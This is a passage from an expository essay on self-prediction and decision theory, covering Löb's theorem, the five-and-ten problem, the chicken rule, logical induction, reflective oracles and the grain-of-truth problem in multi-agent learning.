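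The result depends heavily on exact optimisation. If A shows heads half the time, B's best response is tails, which earns her 0.51 a round, while tossing a fair coin would earn her 0.5025. If both players accepted a loss this small, they could toss coins and forecast each other's probabilities correctly. Foster and Young have shown that perfect rationality can rule out prediction, which is a weaker claim than saying that opponents who appear rational are unpredictable.

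### One method for every player

Both players in the ten rounds of matching pennies used the same method: they forecast the other's next move from the frequencies of past moves, then played the best response to that forecast. A player using this method could have learned to predict a real biased coin, but couldn't recognise an opponent who was using it too. A couldn't have used it to predict herself either. Before round 7 she had shown three heads in six rounds, so the method would have given a 50 per cent chance of heads, although she was certain to show tails.

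A learning method consists of a set of hypotheses with prior weights and a rule for acting on the forecasts. These determine its policy, meaning what it does after each history. If every player uses the method, the other players all follow that policy, and the Bayesian guarantee applies only if the policy has positive weight among the method's own hypotheses. So even a player who never thinks about herself needs a correct description of her own method, because the other players are using it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about artificial agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. To model others accurately, an agent has to allow for their forecasts of it, which gives it a reason to include itself in its model of the world.

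To meet this condition, a designer needs a set of policies that contains the best response to a mixture of its own members. Adding the method's present policy to the list isn't enough, because this changes the forecasts, and the best response to the new forecasts may be a policy that isn't on the list. Finding a suitable set is a fixed-point problem like solving f(p) = p, but for a set of policies instead of a number. Only small sets of this kind were known until 2016, when Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large one by giving every player access to a shared "reflective oracle", which randomises when a definite answer would contradict itself.

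## Programs that reason about their own output (2010–2019)

A computer program can learn about itself by reading its own code, whereas players who share a learning method can discover that they share it only by watching each other. From 2010 a small group of programmers and mathematicians, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, asked whether an agent could choose well by analysing its own code as it would any other program.

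In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The world is a program that runs the agent's program and returns a payoff, and the agent has the code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I output A, the world returns U", then outputs the A that goes with the largest U it has found.

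Slepnev tried this on Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's code. The agent can easily prove that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second.

The agent will output only one action, so its conditionals about other actions all have false "if" clauses. Slepnev explained why this need not mislead it. If the agent found a proof that some action would bring a billion dollars, it would take that action. The "if" clause would then be true, so the agent would have to receive the billion unless arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent therefore never acts on a conditional that is too good to be true. But the argument does not cover conditionals that are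 too bad to be true, since an agent that finds one avoids the action and never tests the conditional.

### Löb's theorem

How such a conditional can arise depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to an essay in *Inference*, he was answering Leon Henkin's question about whether a sentence that states its own provability has a proof.

Fix a formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "P has a proof in this system". Löb's theorem is

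□(□P → P) → □P.

If the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true, it can prove P. Henkin's sentence meets this condition trivially, so the system can prove it.

Löb's theorem implies that a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only for those P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system thinks that the sentence holds for every P. If P is "0 = 1", for example, the sentence amounts to "there is no proof that 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. Gödel had shown that a consistent system cannot prove this.

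The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, and P is then true by the theorem's assumption. So if S has a proof, P is true, which is what S states. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves S, and from S it proves P.

### The five-and-ten problem

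*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent whose only goal is money and who can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. The agent's program spends a fixed amount of time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The world's program pays the agent the value of the note it takes.

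The agent might not take the 10, even though it seems certain to. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search is long enough to find.
2. The agent then finds a proof of a sentence with x larger than y, so it takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its condition is true and its consequence false, so the second half of P is true as well.
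5. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the formal system can prove this from the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical error. The statement "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense of "if", because the agent doesn't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this statement spurious. More thinking doesn't help, since an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the 10.

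The program is slightly rigged, because it takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 when it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each note yields, then take the better note. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the 10, because the correct sentences have short proofs from the world's code. But if a programmer complicates that code without changing what the world pays, the correct proof may become much longer while the spurious one stays short, because a spurious proof doesn't need to analyse the world in detail.

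*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows when the order in which an agent searches for proofs leads it to choose the worse option. (UDT is updateless decision theory, designed for cases like Newcomb's problem.) The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program ever stops, and therefore whether any sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that the action provably yields. Suppose it must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, and it tries 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten. If it were provable that the agent won't take the ten, it would also be provable that taking the ten yields 0, so the agent would keep that value and take the five. A proof that the agent won't take the ten would therefore make its own conclusion true,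 and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the agent instead tries 10 first for the ten-dollar note, it takes the ten. The argument works only if the agent can reason about its own search order, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

### The same search about somebody else

Suppose a program with the same proof-search method studies another agent, B, who takes the 10. The program can prove that B does not take the 5, and therefore that if B takes the 5, B gets a thousand dollars. This conditional is as absurd as the one about the agent itself, but it does no harm, because the program still correctly predicts that B will take the 10. Step 2 of the argument, which goes from a proof to an action, has no counterpart here because B's action does not depend on what the program proves. The sentence "if B takes the 10, B gets 0" is false, so a sound system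 (one that proves only truths) cannot prove it.

Slepnev warned that an agent that reasons about another agent in his way "will fail miserably". He was concerned with what the other agent could have done. These conditionals are enough for a forecaster, but an observer who wants to tell B what taking the 5 would have earned needs something better.

Predicting another agent is different when that agent also acts on proofs about its predictor. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing. In the simplest case, each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would lead each to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and both cooperate. The self-fulfilling proof leads to a good result here, but the same mechanism costs the earlier agent five dollars.

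A forum post, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, shows the fault in an agent with a one-line rule. The agent can have coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to have coffee. By Löb's theorem, it kills itself. The post concludes that a proof that you will do something is not a good reason to do it. Levi and Joyce agreed that the same is true of probabilities. The five-and-ten agent breaks their rule less obviously, because its program never mentions predicting itself.

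If third-party prediction is safe, the agent might treat itself as a third party. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* mentions reasoning about a similar agent, and *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes building a separate counterfactual agent for each choice. Benson-Tilsen notes that a version of this gives correct answers in his model. The agent considers other programs that might replace it and proves what each would receive. A program that takes the 10 provably gets 10, and no fact about the original agent interferes with the proof.

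But an agent repaired this way can no longer recognise copies of itself. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a different program whose output always matches the agent's. If the agent replaces only its own program and leaves the predictor's unchanged, taking both boxes always appears to pay $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both and gets $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000. Slepnev's original agent can avoid this by proving that the two programs always give the same output.

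### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov suggested another repair, which Slepnev (2011) set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately.

Suppose the system proved both that taking the 10 yields 10 and that it yields 0. It would then prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. By the new rule the agent would take it, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so the only payoff it proves for taking the 10 is 10.

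The agent has in effect become a contrarian that acts against any proof about what it will do. No such proof ever appears, because no forecast of the contrarian machine can be correct. The agent still does something definite, and a stronger formal system may be able to prove what that is, although the agent's own system cannot.

Benson-Tilsen proved that, in his model, an agent that knows only its possible actions and payoffs must in effect try the highest conceivable payoff first for every action to guarantee the best choice. If the system then proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest payoff and take an action that the system had ruled out. This fits the gap in Slepnev's first argument, where testing exposed conditionals that put an action's payoff too high but not those that put it too low.

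The rule has serious drawbacks. Slepnev's version needs an oracle that no computer can have, and the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to edit its code might delete the rule. He also notes that the rule does not carry over easily to probabilities, since an agent that takes any action it assigns probability 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

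*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises a further objection. Suppose the agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and brain scans prove that it will picture only the 5. Taking the 10 would require it to picture the 10 too, which contradicts the scans, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. The agent seems to have reached a spurious conclusion without first proving anything about its choice. The objection fails against an agent with an oracle, because the same two facts imply that it won't take the 10, and the rule covers every such implication. But an agent with a limited search may find the bad payoff and miss the proof that would have triggered the rule. As the post also points out, the rule only blocks a contradiction and doesn't settle what "if I took the 10" should mean.

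One proposed definition uses the length of proofs, assuming that a sensible conditional has a shorter proof than a silly one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a case in which Garrabrant's version of this idea picks the wrong payoff. Slepnev had made a similar complaint in the comments on his 2011 post, saying he could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer.

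### Uncertainty and forced exploration

Real machines can malfunction, so an agent should never be completely certain what it will do. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, so an agent that is certain it won't take the 10 has to divide 0 by 0. Even a tiny chance of taking it avoids this particular problem.

The answer may still be absurd. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose, to use invented figures, that left is worth 5 and right is worth 10, but that a damaged agent going right would get only 1. The agent correctly calculates that it can expect 1 if it goes right, so it keeps going left. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent 95 per cent sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can make the usual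 spurious argument on the assumption that it is.

Checking whether the agent's beliefs are true would not reveal the fault. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An adviser gives 99 per cent probability to "if you take action 1, you get 1" and to "if you take action 2, you get 5". The agent takes action 2, and both sentences turn out to be true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1.

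The agent could instead gather real data by *epsilon-exploration*, taking a random action a small fraction of the time. If it picks a note at random 2 per cent of the time, it takes the 5 on 1 per cent of rounds and loses five cents a round on average, but it learns what each note pays. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. They suggest making the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do, which is another form of the chicken rule.

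Exploration can also mislead an agent when the world responds to what kind of agent it is. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read his code. If he stole only on a rare random impulse, the interviewer might not foresee the theft and he might profit, but if his policy were to steal, he would not be hired. The opposite error occurs in Newcomb's problem. If the agent normally takes both boxes and the predictor's copy of it randomises separately, then on the rare rounds when the agent takes only one box, that box will nearly always be empty. Slepnev remarked in 2011 that a repair of this kind requires the copies to share their random numbers, which is unrealistic.

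### Probabilities that describe themselves

An agent that relies on proof can only treat a sentence about itself as settled or not settled, while probabilities allow finer answers. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probabilities to get around this obstacle. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result that a language can contain its own probability function.

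The paradox would return if the system were always certain what its own probabilities are. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 0.3". If the system's probability for G is below 0.3, it is certain that G is true, so the probability should be 1. If its probability is 0.3 or more, it is certain that G is false, so the probability should be 0. No probability for G is therefore consistent. This is the strict contrarian's response map, with the jump at 0.3 instead of 0.5.

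Christiano and his co-authors proposed a slightly weaker requirement. If the system's probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system must be certain that the probability lies between a and b. The system can then give G a probability of exactly 0.3. It is certain that G's probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower limits around 0.3, but it gives only a probability of 0.3 to the claim that G's probability is below 0.3. An outside observer can see that G is false, since its probability is not below 0.3. On the graph of the response map, the requirement allows any value at the jump, so a vertical line joins the two halves and the diagonal can cross it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that consistent probabilities exist for all sentences at once, though it gives no way to compute them.

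The system satisfies this requirement, but according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, it cannot give positive probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey a reflection principle stated inside the language. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) offers a philosophical alternative that adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. But for some sentences, her theory may specify only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

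### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a method, which a computer could in principle run, for handling uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must already be certain of the answer, but a reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably assign it a probability of 10 per cent.

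"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.4 means anyone may buy or sell the share for 40 cents. A theorem prover slowly publishes new theorems, and each day the reasoner posts new prices. The traders are programs that react to the prices and run in polynomial time, meaning their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

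Suppose that every day a certain sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1 in the end, without knowing what the sentence means. If this went on forever, the trader's gains would be unlimited, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1. Ramsey and others had defended ordinary probability theory by arguing that a rational person never accepts bets that guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bets that someone can find with limited computation.

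They then proved that a program can meet this standard, a result that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restates for any theorem prover. The program has to set prices before the traders react, but the right prices depend on the reaction, a problem it solves with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a trader would buy 0.8 − v shares at price v, where a negative number means a sale. Adding the purchase to the price always gives 0.8, and at that price the trader does nothing. In general, the program looks for prices that stay the same, within a tiny error, after this kind of adjustment. It combines more and more traders into one large trader, keeps each within a budget, and sets prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

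This works because every trader must respond continuously to prices. A trader that bought one share below 0.8 and sold one share at 0.8 or above would push every price below 0.8 up to 1 and every other price down to 0, so no price would be stable. Grunberg and Modigliani had to assume that the public responds continuously to a forecast, but Garrabrant and colleagues can require continuity because they define what counts as a trader.

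### A sentence about its own price

A sentence can still be true when its price is low and false when its price is high. For each day n, consider the sentence "my price on day n is below 0.8", which is true if its price that day is 0.7 and false if it is 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the day-n price of the sentence about day n converges to 0.8 as n grows. The same holds for any rational number p strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.8.

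If the price were 0.7 on infinitely many days, a trader who bought on those days would gain 30 cents a share. If it were 0.9 on infinitely many days, a seller would gain 90 cents a share. Either pattern would let some trader exploit the market, so the price has to settle at 0.8, moving between very slightly below and very slightly above. If traders could predict that the price would be below 0.8 on more than 80 per cent of days, they would buy, and if they could predict that it would be below on fewer, they would sell. The sentence therefore looks 80 per cent likely to be true to any efficient trader.

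Even with these prices, the contrarian's response map has no fixed point. Each day's price is wrong by about 0.2 or about 0.8, because the sentence is either true or false. Someone with enough computing power could calculate the price precisely and know whether the sentence is true. The inductor achieves the kind of success that Foster and Vohra obtained by randomizing. Its method is deterministic, but it replaces randomness with price movements too small and irregular for the traders to use.

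A logical inductor learns to estimate its own probabilities accurately on ordinary sentences. If it assigns a sentence probability 0.75 on day n, then once it has learned the pattern, it will assign a probability near 1 to the statement that this probability is above 0.7. The guarantee covers any sequence of such statements that a program can write out efficiently, except where the probability is extremely close to the stated threshold. The margin around the threshold shrinks over time. As in the 2013 work, the reasoner lacks exact knowledge of its own probabilities at the threshold but has it nearly everywhere else.

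Trusting one's later beliefs is harder, and formal proof handles it badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a "Löbian obstacle", in which an agent becomes inconsistent if its trust in its future self rests on trusting whatever its own reasoning will prove. An agent that trusts its future self without a reason may put off a task for ever, since it can always do the task later. A logical inductor has a weaker but useful kind of trust. The probability it assigns to a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects to assign later. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later assign a sentence more than 95 per cent, it assigns the sentence at least 95 per cent now.

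Garrabrant and colleagues deliberately allow exceptions to the inductor's trust in its future beliefs. One involves the sentence "the price of this sentence next year will be below 0.5". Given that next year's price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor should assign it a probability near 0. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns about 0.5. The inductor can therefore expect its future beliefs to be accurate in general and still do better than its future self on a paradoxical sentence.

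All these guarantees apply only in the long run. The paper describes the running time as "abysmal", and nobody can compute in general how long the prices will take to become good. The algorithm also cannot choose which questions to work on.

The main gap in using logical induction to choose actions is what *Logical Induction* calls *counterpossible* questions, or questions about what would follow from something impossible. An agent whose code makes it take the 5 faces such a question when it considers the 10. Suppose an inductor's price for "the agent takes the 10" has fallen to 0.001, and its price for "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" to 0.0009. Both prices are almost exactly right, since both sentences are false. Yet dividing the second by the first gives a 90 per cent chance that the 10 would yield nothing. If the agent avoids the 10 for that reason, traders have almost nothing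 to gain by correcting the ratio. Logical induction removes much of the paradox from self-prediction, but it therefore does not solve the five-and-ten problem.

### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant treat these difficulties as parts of one problem, which they illustrate by comparing two agents. Alexei, the kind of agent most theories of rational choice describe, is playing a video game. He acts on the game only through the controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and no controller marks the boundary between them.

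Demski and Garrabrant's example agent, Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about, so an accurate picture of that world must include the picture itself. They compare this to drawing a map of an unfinished road for builders who will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. Reflective oracles handle such cases by randomising, but agents that use them still know every consequence of their beliefs, which is impossible for Emmy. Logical induction does not assume that agents know all these consequences, and Demski and Garrabrant call it an early attempt.

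They also consider a predictor that tells Emmy what she will do. If more than one announcement would come true once made, the predictor can control her by choosing which one to make. But how Emmy would respond to each announcement determines which ones would come true, so she can benefit from choosing those responses well.

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem because it exposes a confusion in the simplest possible setting, where the agent knows everything and need only choose the larger sum. They do not expect future machines to get into trouble by working out their own actions. A person who knows that she will take the 10 may have only an absurd idea of what would happen if she took the 5, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she takes the 10 anyway. But a formal agent can know that it will take the 5 and have only an absurd idea of what would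 happen if it took the 10.

The right answer looks obvious to anyone outside the problem, who can replace the agent with a different one and compare the payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the world into an agent and a hole where the agent fits, and that making this division is most of what solving the problem requires. Emmy has to make it from inside the problem, and Demski and Garrabrant say nobody yet knows how to describe what people do when they succeed at this.

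## Reflective oracles, which let machines ask about themselves (2015–2026)

Emmy is smaller than the world she has to model, and even unlimited computing power would not be enough for her to model it. The standard ideal predictor is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It is a Bayesian mixture of every hypothesis that a program can express, and each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its prior weight. It learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but no program can carry out the calculation exactly. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, drew attention to the case where the predictor's surroundings contain the predictor itself. No program can generate what happens in those surroundings, so they are not among the predictor's hypotheses.

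Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program but can't, in general, predict another machine with a halting oracle. They proposed instead a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that can use that same oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

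### What the oracle answers

The machines are ordinary programs that can also toss coins and consult the oracle. Each one reads a history, such as a record of past moves, and outputs 0 or 1. A question to the oracle specifies a machine, a history and a threshold p. The oracle answers 1 if the machine's probability of outputting 1 is greater than p, and 0 if it is less. If the two are equal, the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random with any odds. It makes a fresh random draw for every question, including repeated ones.

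Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6. The oracle must answer 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at a threshold of 0.7, but it can give either answer at a threshold of exactly 0.6.

Some machines never finish. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. In between, it has a cut-off of its own, say 0.4, and answers 1 below the cut-off and 0 above it. In effect it shares out the missing 0.2, so that the machine counts as giving 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Another machine can find the cut-off as closely as it likes by asking about 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, and so on. (The version of Leike and colleagues, discussed below, lets the oracle answer at random anywhere in the gap.)

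This sharing out is useful because no program can list exactly the machines that always finish, and so none can list exactly the machines that give proper probabilities. With the oracle, a designer can list all machines, and each gives proper probabilities once the oracle has filled its gaps. The oracle doesn't reveal which machines had gaps, so it can't be used to solve the halting problem.

### Two machines that reverse the answer

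A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by randomizing its answer when a machine is built to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and the machine would never output 1. If 1 − a were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − a must be 0.5, and the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability.

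If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − a = 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, and the machine outputs 1 on 30 per cent of runs. The probabilistic logic of 2013 also assigned 0.3 to its self-referring sentence, but that sentence was false. Here a forecast of 0.3 is correct because the oracle's answer is random.

A second machine can determine this by querying the oracle about the contrarian at thresholds of 0.29 and 0.31, where the answers are definite. It can't determine the contrarian's output on a particular run. If it repeats the contrarian's own query at 0.3, it gets an independent draw, which matches the contrarian's only 58 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing 0 is right 70 per cent of the time.

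There is still no correct forecast for a contrarian machine that reads the exact probability stated in a forecast and always acts against it. Machines with a reflective oracle can't do this because they cannot read the exact probability. They can only compare it with thresholds, and the comparison is unreliable when the threshold equals the probability.

### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer every question about every machine at once, which the two examples worked by hand don't establish. Their proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that assign each point a set of points. It guarantees that some point belongs to its own set if the sets are never empty, contain the straight line between any two of their members, and don't lose points in the limit.

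The "point" is a pair of infinite lists. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. The rule corrects such a pair. A question's entry becomes 1 if the listed probability for the machine it asks about is above the question's threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. A machine's new entry depends on its next step. If the machine is about to toss a coin, the new entry is the average of the entries for the two states it may reach. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed probability of each answer. When the correction can leave a pair unchanged, the first list is a reflective oracle and the second describes the behaviour of every machine that uses it.

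In the surviving pair for the contrarian at 0.3, the oracle answers yes to the question with probability 0.7, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The correction rule allows any value at the point where the contrarian's response jumps, as the probabilistic logic of 2013 did.

The general proof gives no way of finding the answers. For some finite collections of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a constructive method, which turns the questions into a game whose equilibria supply the answers. The contrarian at 0.3 becomes a game with three players. The main player gets 0.3 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, she gets 1 if the second player chooses 0, and nothing otherwise. The third player is included only to make the second player choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. If that probability is a, the main player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is 1 − a.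 She is willing to randomise only when this equals the 0.3 she gets for choosing 0, so a must be 0.7.

### Agents that use the oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose it is again choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, with values of 0.5 and 1. The agent describes a machine whose probability of outputting 1 is one half plus half the difference in value between taking the ten and taking the five, or 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5, gets the answer 1, and takes the ten.

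The agent doesn't search for proofs, so no spurious proof can mislead it. But Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it already has a program that correctly gives the result of each action, including the one it won't take. The agents that searched for proofs could be misled because they had to work out those results themselves.

The method is most useful when the world contains other agents of the same kind. In matching pennies, the value of heads to A depends on what B will do, which depends on B's question to the oracle about A. Two programs that tried to settle this by running each other would never stop. The oracle answers both questions at once, and the only consistent answers are fair coin tosses. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. Game theorists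 usually list the players separately from the rest of the world, but here an opponent is just another program in the agent's surroundings.

### Approximating the oracle

No computer can be a reflective oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's odds to within a known margin, say one third, a contrarian could run that program on the question about itself and do the opposite of the likelier answer. The contrarian's behaviour would then be certain, so the oracle's odds would have to be 0 or 1. The program's estimate would be close enough to show which, and the contrarian would make that answer false. This is the usual diagonal argument, and randomising the oracle's answers doesn't avoid it because the contrarian uses the odds, not a random answer.

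A computer can approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, but there is no way to tell at any stage how close it is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe such a search in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The search works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it has tentative probabilities for the oracle's answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks that nothing they have done so far contradicts the probabilities. Then it adds one more question and refines the earlier probabilities slightly. If every way of doing so leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

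At each stage the search has only finitely many choices, and at least one never fails, because a reflective oracle exists. The search therefore returns to any given stage only finitely often, and the odds for each question settle. Such an oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program's answers converge to it. But nobody can tell whether the current answers are final, since the next step might expose a contradiction and overturn them.

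### A grain of truth for everyone

Players who learn about each other need a set of policies that contains the best responses to mixtures of its own members. Kalai and Lehrer found such a set for the prisoner's dilemma, but Leike and colleagues note that it no longer works if someone adds tit for tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Their own set consists of every policy that a machine can carry out with one particular reflective oracle. It includes every policy that an ordinary program can carry out.

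Since the oracle fills the gaps left by machines that never finish, a machine can compute a weighted mixture of all the policies in the set, so the mixture is in the set too. (A mixture of all ordinary computable policies is not an ordinary computable policy, which is why Solomonoff induction does not include itself.) The best response to the mixture is also in the set, because a machine can find it by asking the oracle which action is worth more. If two actions are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is a best response.

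The weather that every ordinary Bayesian failed to predict illustrates the difference. In the reflective version, a machine queries the oracle about whether the predictor's forecast is above one half, then produces the opposite weather. That machine is already on the predictor's list, so it has some positive weight, say one in a million. By the usual guarantee, the squared errors then add up to at most about 6.9 on average. The error is more than one half on any day when the forecast isn't exactly one half, so there can be only about 28 such days on average. After them the forecast is exactly 0.5 forever, and the weather becomes a coin toss whose odds approach even.

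Surprisingly, a mixture of infinitely many hypotheses can give a prediction of exactly 0.5, because it includes machines that never finish and the oracle determines what those machines count as predicting. Wyeth and colleagues use this freedom to explain how players can be exactly indifferent between two actions.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply choose whatever action is best given their beliefs. The paper had suggested that the solution would follow, but did not explicitly construct the set of policies. Wyeth and colleagues supply the construction and the proof, and extend the oracle to machines with more than two possible outputs. In a repeated game, their players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate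 Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round come close to tossing fair coins, although they are not instructed to randomise.

Players who don't know the game may never get that far. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player A repeats heads, heads, tails while player B always shows heads. A wins two rounds in three, and either player could win every round by changing policy. But each starts out nearly certain that deviating will bring zero reward forever, so neither tries it. Their beliefs about what actually happens are accurate, but a grain of truth doesn't correct their beliefs about actions they never try. Thompson sampling solves this by making players explore. Each player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. If all players do this, the probability that each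 one's policy is close to a best response approaches 1.

### How it gets past the impossibility results

The reflective set fails only one of Nachbar's four conditions, purity, which requires every randomising policy to have a deterministic stand-in that takes only actions the original might have taken. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that has no stand-in. In round t, it asks the oracle whether the t-th machine on the list is more likely than not to output 1, and does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the set is on the list, say at number 50, so in round 50 this policy is certain to do something else. The same trick defeats predictors, but here it helps them, because Nachbar's argument relies on replacing a randomising policy with a deterministic one that an opponent can work out and beat, and the reflective set doesn't always contain such a replacement.

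Foster and Young's result depends on adding random amounts from a continuous range to the payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games can't have such payoffs, because each game must be described by a machine and there are far fewer machines than numbers in a continuous range. This answers the charge of contradiction, but Foster and Young's theorem still holds for continuous payoffs. Anyone who thinks real payoffs vary continuously and real players optimise exactly should still expect the players to fail.

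### Rules that cover only part of the world

So far, the predictor has needed the complete truth to be among its hypotheses. A predictor inside the world is more likely to have a few reliable rules and no idea about the rest. The standard test case is a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits may be anything, even a sequence no program can generate. A person would soon see the rule and predict half the bits perfectly.

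Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail this test. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) constructed a sequence that obeys the rule, using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits. On this sequence, the predictor's probability for the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1. It fails partly because its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and a version that rescales them does learn the rule.

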